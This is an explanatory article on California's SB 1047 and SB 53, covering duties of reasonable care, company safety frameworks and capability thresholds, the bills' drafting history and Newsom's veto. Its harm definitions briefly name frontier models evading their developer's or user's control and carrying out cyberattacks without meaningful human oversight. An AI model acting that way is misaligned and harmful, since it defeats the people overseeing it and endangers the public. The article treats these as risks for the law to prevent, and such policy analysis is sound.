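# How California moved from SB 1047's duty of reasonable care to SB 53's developer-defined thresholds for catastrophic risk

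## What safety frameworks, thresholds and reasonable care mean

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers, and in a dispute a court would have decided whether a company had been careful enough. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, instead requires the largest developers to publish how they recognise and manage catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use, and to follow what they publish. It largely leaves each company to decide whether its plan is good enough. *California’s SB 53*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

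### Frontier models and company frameworks

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA, 2024), which companies agreed to in May 2024, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. This standard rises as models improve, which suits a voluntary pledge but not a statute, because a company about to train a model cannot tell how capable the most advanced models will be when it finishes.

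Legislators therefore base their thresholds on computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition. SB 1047 would have regulated computing clusters as well as models, covering clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

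Computing power is only a proxy for danger, since a model trained with more than 10^26 operations can be harmless and a smaller one might not be. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too.

A safety framework is a company's written plan for dealing with a model that turns out to be dangerous. Its core is a set of rules of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". Each rule needs a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will act, and a test of whether a model has reached that level. It also needs safeguards to apply when a model does reach it, such as filters on the model's output or tighter security around its weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the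 model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has such a rule for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must have suitable security controls in place during development. A higher level, "Critical", requires safeguards during development even if the company has no plans to release the model.

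Testing for a threshold like that takes several kinds of evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it automated parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. None of these results directly shows whether the model gives "meaningful help", so under the framework someone who works for the developer has to judge. Some companies have tried to leave less room for judgement. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because the science of risk assessment is still young.

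A company that writes its own safety thresholds can also revise them, sometimes just as they begin to matter. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework.

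### Voluntary promises, 2023 to 2025

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any American law required them to. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December.

A few firms already had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

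The Seoul text is fairly demanding about thresholds. Companies were to define when severe risks, unless adequately reduced, would be "deemed intolerable", and to explain how they had chosen those thresholds. They were to take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and to monitor how close their models were to the thresholds. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. But the commitments were voluntary, the text contains no penalty, and companies could change their approach if they publicly disclosed the change and their reasons.

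Four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025, when METR counted twelve published frameworks. Six of the original sixteen signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not among METR's twelve. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, nine contain capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver and Cohere, both original signatories. This doesn't necessarily violate the commitments, which allow a company to define its thresholds by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model.

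The frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. Under a voluntary system, an outsider who wanted to hold the company to its policy first had to find out which version applied, and could then enforce it only through publicity.

### Scope thresholds, harm definitions and capability thresholds

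Discussions of SB 1047 and SB 53 use "threshold" for different things, and the bills' texts do little to clarify the term. The drafters of SB 1047 used it for the amount of computing power that would bring a model under the bill. In SB 53's framework clause, it refers to the points at which a developer judges that a model has a dangerous ability.

A scope threshold determines who must comply. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Checking these criteria takes accounting and engineering knowledge, but no expertise in biology or hacking.

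A harm definition describes the damage that the law is meant to prevent. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion describe the scale of the harm. People sometimes call them thresholds, but no model is tested against them before release.

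A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical weapons, for example, includes no casualty figure or dollar amount.

SB 1047 and SB 53 both use the figure $500 million, but they do not share a threshold. In SB 1047 it was an amount of damage in the definition of harm, and in SB 53 it is an amount of revenue in the scope threshold.

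To turn a harm definition into a capability threshold, a developer has to start with the event, say an epidemic that kills more than 50 people, and work back to the help someone would need to cause it. METR calls this step a threat model, a plausible pathway from a model's abilities to catastrophe. The developer then has to decide how much of that help a model may supply before the company acts, and which test results would show that the model has reached that level. Two competent teams could start from the same harm definition and arrive at very different thresholds. SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in large part over who may review this reasoning.

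### Reasonable care as a legal standard

Reasonable care is the general standard of negligence law, the branch of civil law that deals with harm caused by carelessness. It means the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances, so a defendant cannot escape liability just by showing that it sincerely believed its precautions were enough. California's Civil Code calls this "ordinary care", in a section that the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of SB 1047.

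In an ordinary lawsuit, a jury, or a judge sitting without one, decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, usually after somebody has been hurt. The court considers what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, not what seems obvious in hindsight. A judge can sometimes order a defendant to change its conduct before any harm occurs.

Common practice in an industry is evidence of what is reasonable, but it does not settle the question. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Following rivals' practices will therefore usually help an AI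 developer in court, but the developer may still be found liable.

The same judge, Learned Hand, later gave a rough formula for when a risk is unreasonable. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a safeguard would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 billion in damage, the formula calls for it whenever it costs less than $100,000. Lawyers treat the formula as a guide to thinking, and juries generally use the prudent person standard instead. Reasonable care is hard to judge for frontier models because *L* may be enormous but nobody has a reliable figure for *P*. A court would have to estimate *P* with the help of opposing experts.

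The duty of reasonable care predates SB 1047. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard of the common law and already covers the training and release of AI models. He predicted that a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would face lawsuits under existing law and would probably lose. That prediction is a little too confident, because plaintiffs must also prove that the carelessness caused their injury, which is harder when a criminal used the model to do the damage. But he was right about the existing standard, which Newsom's veto left in place. The veto blocked a version of the duty written for frontier models, which the state's Attorney General could have enforced.

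A disclosure duty, by contrast, requires a company to publish certain facts, and the enforcer checks whether it has published them and whether they are true. An accurate nutrition label satisfies a labelling law however unhealthy the food is. A duty to keep a published promise goes further, because the enforcer compares the company's conduct with what it promised, but the company still writes the standard by which it is judged.

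Whether a developer followed its own safety framework is a separate question from whether it took reasonable care. Suppose a developer announces that it will add safeguards once a model can lead a novice through every step of making a known pathogen, while its competitors all act much earlier. It finds in testing that a new model falls just short of that threshold, and releases it without safeguards. The developer has disclosed its rule and kept it, but a jury might still find that a prudent developer would have acted sooner. Another company promises to repeat its tests every three months and misses a quarter, although its model is safe. It has broken its promise but may still have taken reasonable care.

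A law that enforces promises can catch conduct that negligence law would allow, and vice versa. It also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, since a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is harder to break than one that sets a deadline or a test score. SB 53 requires developers to disclose their promises and keep them. SB 1047 would have done the same by making developers publish and follow a safety plan, and thezvi regarded transparency as the main thing the bill would have added to existing law. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 also set a standard of care against which the state could judge the plan.

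### Chronology

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act moved through the state legislature while California was still working on SB 53. The act has two signing dates because New York allows chapter amendments, which are changes that the governor and legislature agree on before she signs a bill and enact afterwards.

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- August 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047.
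- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- 17 June 2025: The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, formed after the veto, publishes its report.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, listed in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
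- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, the date given in National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025).
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).
- 1 January 2027: The RAISE Act takes effect, the date given in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

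## SB 1047: a duty of reasonable care, judged by the state

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024. The duty of reasonable care did not appear until August. Until June, the bill relied on something much closer to a capability threshold set by the state.

### The list of hazardous capabilities

Wiener's original text of 7 February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to enable one of four harms in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model:

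- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

The definition included abilities that would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring them out. A developer therefore could not rely on how the model behaved right after its initial training.

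Before training a model large enough to fall under the bill, called a "covered model", the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. For example, the developer could make the determination if the planned model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities. It then had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

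A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had much heavier duties. It had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, write and follow a safety and security protocol, and implement all "covered guidance", which included federal and state guidance, industry best practice and the standards of outside bodies. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite these measures, the developer could not begin training. After training, it had to test the model and reconsider the determination.

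The bill thus defined the threshold in words that were the same for every developer. It set no test scores and left each developer to name in its protocol the "specific tests and test results" that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. But the protocol also had to meet any further criteria that the Frontier Model Division set in its guidance for keeping a hazardous model safe, so a state office could have gone a long way towards writing the thresholds itself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 20 March version listed further powers for the Division. It was to issue standards and best practices, accredit outside certifiers, and draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom a hazardous capability had injured.

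### How the exemption came and went

The determination became optional on 16 April. In that day's version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer "may" decide whether its model qualifies for a "limited duty exemption", where earlier versions had "shall", so it could skip the determination and accept the full set of duties. The same version removed from the covered guidance best practices that only academics or non-profits recognised, as well as the standards of outside bodies. Under the benchmark comparison, a model now also had to be no more capable in general than the safe model, in addition to scoring lower on the benchmarks.

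By 5 June the drafters had softened the test, so that a developer qualified if it could provide "reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Previously, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability.

The exemption lasted only two more weeks. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed abolishing it for two reasons. First, it quoted a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, that developers had to determine whether a model qualified before training it but could only find out by training and testing it. The Chamber said the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". A developer without an exemption could still train its model under the full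 duties, so that conclusion doesn't follow. But the Chamber was right that a developer can certify very little about a model that doesn't exist yet, and the committee agreed with it on that. Second, the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so the committee thought it made little sense to exempt some of them.

The committee also removed the term "hazardous capability", because the bill had been switching between it and "critical harm", and each definition relied on the other. The requirement that a harm be significantly harder to cause without the model had also produced odd results. In the committee's example, the bill might not have covered a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee rewrote the whole bill in terms of the risk that a model would cause or enable a critical harm.

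These amendments went into the 20 June version, as the list in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) confirms. They made the bill stricter by imposing the full duties on every developer of a covered model and by firming up the ban on releasing dangerous models. Earlier drafts had said developers must "refrain" from release, which the committee thought might mean only that they should try. But the amendments also removed the only provision that depended on whether a model had a particular ability. This was the closest thing the bill had to a state capability threshold, and it was gone more than three months before Newsom vetoed the bill. Developers now had to judge whether the risk was unreasonable, which depends on a model's safeguards and potential users as well as its capabilities.

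### From assurance to care

The June version still required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. Wiener changed this in amendments dated 15 August, which were added to the bill on 19 August. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that they changed the standard to "reasonable care", removed the Frontier Model Division, and made false statements to the authorities subject only to civil penalties instead of prosecution for perjury. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, presented the changes as a response to industry, academics and open-source developers. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill had always been meant as "light-touch, common-sense legislation".

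Reasonable assurance, a term from auditing, means a high but not absolute level of confidence. It concerns a result, in this case that the developer won't produce a dangerously risky model, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. Suppose nobody yet knows how to rule out that a new model could help someone design a pathogen. A developer that has run every test a prudent laboratory would run has taken care in its testing, but it still can't offer assurance about the model. Releasing that model might still be careless. Replacing assurance with care made the duty easier to meet where the science was weakest, and it gave the courts a standard they had long applied to other industries.

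In June, the Assembly committee created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division, because it was giving the Division new powers over auditors and compute thresholds. The August amendments abolished the Division but kept the Board, and some of the Division's work passed to the state's existing Government Operations Agency. The enrolled bill expanded the Board to nine members and required it to approve the agency's rules and guidance.

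| Version | What the developer had to show | Outside guidance | State body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | That it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability; failing that, a protocol giving reasonable assurance of safety | Implement all of it | Frontier Model Division |
| 16 April | The same, but the determination is optional and earns an exemption | Implement a shorter list | Frontier Model Division |
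| 20 June | Reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The category of covered guidance disappears | Frontier Model Division under a five-member Board |
| Enrolled, 3 September | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Consider it | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board |

### Models and harms in the enrolled bill

The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer was to make a reasonable estimate of that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The February version had no cost condition and also covered smaller models that performed about as well as a model of that size. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in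 June 2024 that the most advanced models then available had used roughly a tenth of the required computing power, so the bill targeted the next generation of models.

A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model became a developer itself if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer kept some responsibility for altered copies, which the bill called covered model derivatives. However, the clause on fine-tuned copies covered those made with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million, so on a literal reading a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars was not a derivative. The cost condition, which was not in the June text, looks like a drafting error, and a court might have disregarded it, particularly since the developer also had to guard against unsafe modifications of the original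 model.

Critical harm kept the four kinds of damage from the February list, with changes. It covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence
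- other grave harms of comparable severity

In each case the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths or injuries were enough.

The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier version of this exclusion had worried the Assembly committee, because the public source might itself be the output of another advanced model. The enrolled text partly addressed this by requiring that the information be available from sources other than a covered model. A developer was also not responsible if its model was one component of a larger system and did not materially contribute to the system's ability to do harm.

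### Duties before training and before release

Section 22603(a) required a developer, before training a model, to protect it reasonably against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and to be able to shut down the training run and every copy under the developer's control. It also required the safety and security protocol, on which most of the other duties depended.

Under section 22603(a)(3), the protocol had to set out protections and procedures that, if carried out successfully, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. It had to identify a testing procedure and explain how the tests accounted for later modifications, including the possibility that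 someone would use the model to build another dangerous one. It also had to describe when the developer would order a full shutdown and how the developer could change the protocol.

The developer then had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, and publish it with redactions for trade secrets, public safety or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the full version. A catch-all clause also required the developer to use reasonable care to take any other appropriate measures, so the protocol was not a complete list of its obligations.

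Section 22603(b) required the developer, before releasing a model, to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to make the model's actions, and any resulting harm, reliably traceable to the model.

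These duties applied before the developer used the model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, whether or not it released the model publicly. A company that used a new model only in-house to write software would have had to complete the assessment first.

The ban in section 22603(c) had the same reach. A developer could not release a model, or use it in-house for other purposes, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The February text had included an equivalent ban on training, but the enrolled bill did not. As worded, the ban on release and use depended on the size of the risk, whereas most of the other duties depended on the developer's efforts. In practice the two tests would have overlapped heavily, because whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends on what the developer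 could have done about it. But a developer that had taken great care over its safeguards might still have had to hold the model back if the remaining danger was large enough.

From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The June draft would not have required audits until 2028, but it was stricter, because a developer would then have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model.

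The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General within 30 days of the model's first use or release, and every year after that. The statement had to assess the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's protocol, even if followed, would not be enough to prevent them. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

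### Who wrote the protocol

Brookings, a research institute, noted in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) that people had described SB 1047 as everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian". The enrolled bill required no licence or state approval before a model was released, though it is easy to assume that it did. The developer, not the state, wrote the safety protocol, chose the tests and decided at what point a result was worrying. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a document defending the August text, stresses that developers were free to decide how to carry out their protocols, and that the bill did not prescribe, for example, a particular way of securing a model.

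The state supplied the standard for judging the protocol. Even if a developer had kept to the capability threshold in its protocol, but competitors thought that threshold far too high, the Attorney General could have argued that a reasonably careful developer would have acted earlier, and that the protocol had therefore failed to meet section 22603(a)(3) from the day the company adopted it.

### How a court would have judged care

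In such a case a court would have turned to section 22606(b), which listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the developer's protocol
2. how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it
3. how the protocol, both as written and as carried out, measured up against those of companies with similarly powerful models
4. how well and how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, assessed and managed the risks of critical harm

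Following the protocol was only one of the four considerations, so a developer that followed a poor plan exactly would have met that one but possibly failed the other three. If a developer departed from an excellent plan because its engineers had found something safer, it could have defended the departure under the first and fourth considerations, though it might also have broken the separate rule to implement the protocol as written.

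The comparison with other developers is the most unusual item on the list. A court can already weigh industry practice, but a company's safety procedures are often private until a lawsuit reveals them. SB 1047 would have made these protocols public, and each new one would have become evidence against any competitor that did less. A company that adopted an unusually strict threshold could have raised the standard for its rivals. But with only a handful of developers at the frontier, all of them could instead have settled on similar, modest protocols and pointed to one another in court. The words "not conclusive" guarded against this because a judge could still find the whole industry careless, as the court did with tugboat operators in *The T.J. Hooper*.

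The consideration about investigation and documentation would have given developers a reason to look for problems, because a thin testing record would itself have been evidence of carelessness. Without that consideration, a company might have preferred not to run a test whose result could later embarrass it.

Section 22603(i) gave the court some outside material for judging reasonable care. It required developers to consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setting bodies. The February draft had required developers to implement such guidance. Under the enrolled text, a developer could consider NIST's advice, reject it for good reasons that it could explain, and still have taken reasonable care. THE Journal therefore overstated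 the requirement when it described reasonable care as including adherence to NIST's safety standards.

### Guidance and binding regulations

SB 1047 would have given the Government Operations Agency two kinds of power, and the difference between them determines how much control the state would have had over a developer's thresholds.

The bill required the agency to issue guidance by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm. The guidance could include more specific components of the duties in section 22603, or requirements under them. For example, the agency could have advised developers to test for biological risk at certain points during training, or to tighten security after particular results. The guidance had to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute and NIST. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls the guidance voluntary,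 and developers did only have to consider it, with no penalty for departing from it. But it would still have carried weight in court, because a developer would have been in a poor position if it had an accident after ignoring the state's own account of reasonable care. The word "requirements" also leaves some doubt about how optional the drafters expected the guidance to be.

By the same date, the agency had to issue binding regulations that reset the number of computing operations that made a newly trained or fine-tuned model a covered model, and that set rules for the annual audits. Only the legislature could change the $100 million and $10 million cost conditions. If the agency missed the deadline for the compute thresholds, the original thresholds stayed in force.

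So the agency could bind companies on the scope threshold but could only advise them on capability thresholds.

Both the guidance and the regulations would have needed the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. LegiPlex shows that this requirement was already in the version of 22 August. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the remaining two members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated, which would have made the industry seat hard to fill.

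### What the Attorney General could do

Only the Attorney General could bring a civil action for penalties under the bill. Injured people kept whatever rights they had under other laws. The main fine depended on *C*, the market cost of the computing power that the developer had used to train the model:

- first violation: up to 0.10 × *C*
- each later violation: up to 0.30 × *C*

Since *C* had to exceed $100 million for a newly trained covered model, the maximum penalty for a first violation was always above $10 million. The June draft had based the penalty on a larger amount, the full cost of developing the model except labour.

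The fine was available only from January 2026, and only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages, legal costs and an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The June version of the bill had required harm or imminent danger for court orders and damages. The enrolled text applied that condition to the main fine but not to injunctions. The Attorney General could therefore have asked a court to stop a release because the protocol was inadequate, before there was any harm or imminent threat, though the company would not have been fined.

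To bring such a case, the Attorney General would have needed information from inside the company. The bill protected employees who reported violations to that office or to the state's Labor Commissioner. It also protected those who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Operators of large computing clusters had to check the identity and purposes of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators and auditors who broke the rules faced smaller fines of $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations.

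### The argument over the duty

Opponents objected that nobody could tell in advance what the duty required. The bill does not define "unreasonable risk", and *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains it circularly, as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. Zoe Lofgren, a Californian member of Congress and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in an August 2024 letter to Wiener that the methods for testing and reducing these risks were immature and that the standards the bill relied on did not yet exist in usable form.

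The bill's defenders replied that SB 1047 made an existing duty clearer than negligence law had left it. They were partly right, since the four considerations and the agency's guidance would have given a developer more direction than a judge's instruction to act prudently. But courts usually apply negligence law after an injury, when they can examine an actual chain of events. Under SB 1047, a company could have faced an injunction over a harm that had not happened and that experts disagreed about. The timetable made this worse, because companies could have been fined from January 2026, a year before the agency's first guidance was due.

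The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was less worried. It thought the required assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and the procedures developers already claimed to follow. If so, writing a protocol was a small burden, and the real dispute was over whether anyone outside the company should be able to find the protocol inadequate.

Critics also feared that courts would judge with hindsight. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that responsibility should rest with the user who meant to do harm, not with a developer who "could not foresee, let alone block" every possible misuse. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote similarly in *Fortune* that August that no developer can predict every use of its model. In principle, negligence law already rules out judgment by hindsight, and the bill's record-keeping would have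 let a careful company show the court what its tests had found at the time. But a judge or juror who has just heard about a catastrophe could still find it more predictable than it was.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were the hardest case. Their developers first worried about the shutdown requirement, because a company cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. The June amendments and the enrolled text addressed this by limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls.

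The duty of care was harder to reconcile with open release, because a developer had to consider what others might do to the model, and removing safeguards takes very little work. The Assembly committee cited a leaked, possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for GPT-4's training data. It compared this with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million. The committee doubted whether an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against anything close to the amount of modification that the bill held the developer responsible for. The August wording eased the problem because it required reasonable care, not a guarantee. But if a model was dangerous without its safeguards and anyone could easily remove them, a court might well have decided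 that a prudent developer would not publish the weights. Supporters of the bill could regard that as the correct result, while many open-source developers saw it as a reason to oppose the whole approach.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, Hank Dempsey, asked the legislature to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they had caused, rather than on enforcement before any harm occurred (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Wiener said his August amendments took the company's concerns into account, but they did so only in part, because developers still had to have an adequate protocol and the Attorney General could still seek an injunction. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* says the changes were enough to win Anthropic's "cautious favor". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's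 "benefits likely outweigh its costs", as quoted in techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

OpenAI opposed the bill to the end. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in the same week as Amodei's letter, arguing that the federal government should set rules for frontier AI and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. OpenAI objected to California regulating frontier models at all, so changing "assurance" to "care" could not resolve its objection.

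## Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a month after the legislature passed it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) told the state senate that he thought the bill targeted the wrong models and rested on too little evidence. He agreed with Wiener about the need to act before a catastrophe, and said California might have to act alone. He did not take up OpenAI's argument that the federal government, rather than California, should set the rules for frontier AI.

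The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Bustamante, in a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, gives the August votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. The Assembly has 80 seats and the Senate has 40, so the bill's supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly.

### The objections in the veto message

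Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope threshold. He thought the key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computing power needed to build a model or on the system's actual risks. He wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

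This objection has some technical basis. thezvi quotes Ashwinee Panda, who expected dangerous abilities to appear in small models as more people copied the laboratories' use of distillation, a method of training a small model on the output of a larger one. The bill would have only partly addressed this, because a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the cost condition. A cheap model would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. That is a good reason to amend the cost condition, but a weaker reason to leave large models without the bill's rules as well.

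Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. For example, the bill would have covered a large model that answered customer service queries but not a small one that helped run an electrical grid.

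thezvi replied that SB 1047 did not regulate functions at all. It asked whether a model was safe to release, and once a general-purpose model is available, the developer has little control over what people do with it. The customer service model could help with a cyberattack the same afternoon. For the catastrophes that the bill was aimed at, this is a convincing answer. Newsom had a better case where a large model had no dangerous abilities, because its developer would still have needed a protocol and an annual audit. The exemption that the legislature dropped in June had been meant for such developers.

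Newsom's remaining objection concerned evidence. He would not accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the phrase, but the press release issued with the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), applies it to frontier models, "their capabilities and attendant risks". He seems to have meant a study of how quickly the models are improving and what dangers follow. His examples of the right approach were the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and his own agencies' work on threats to infrastructure.

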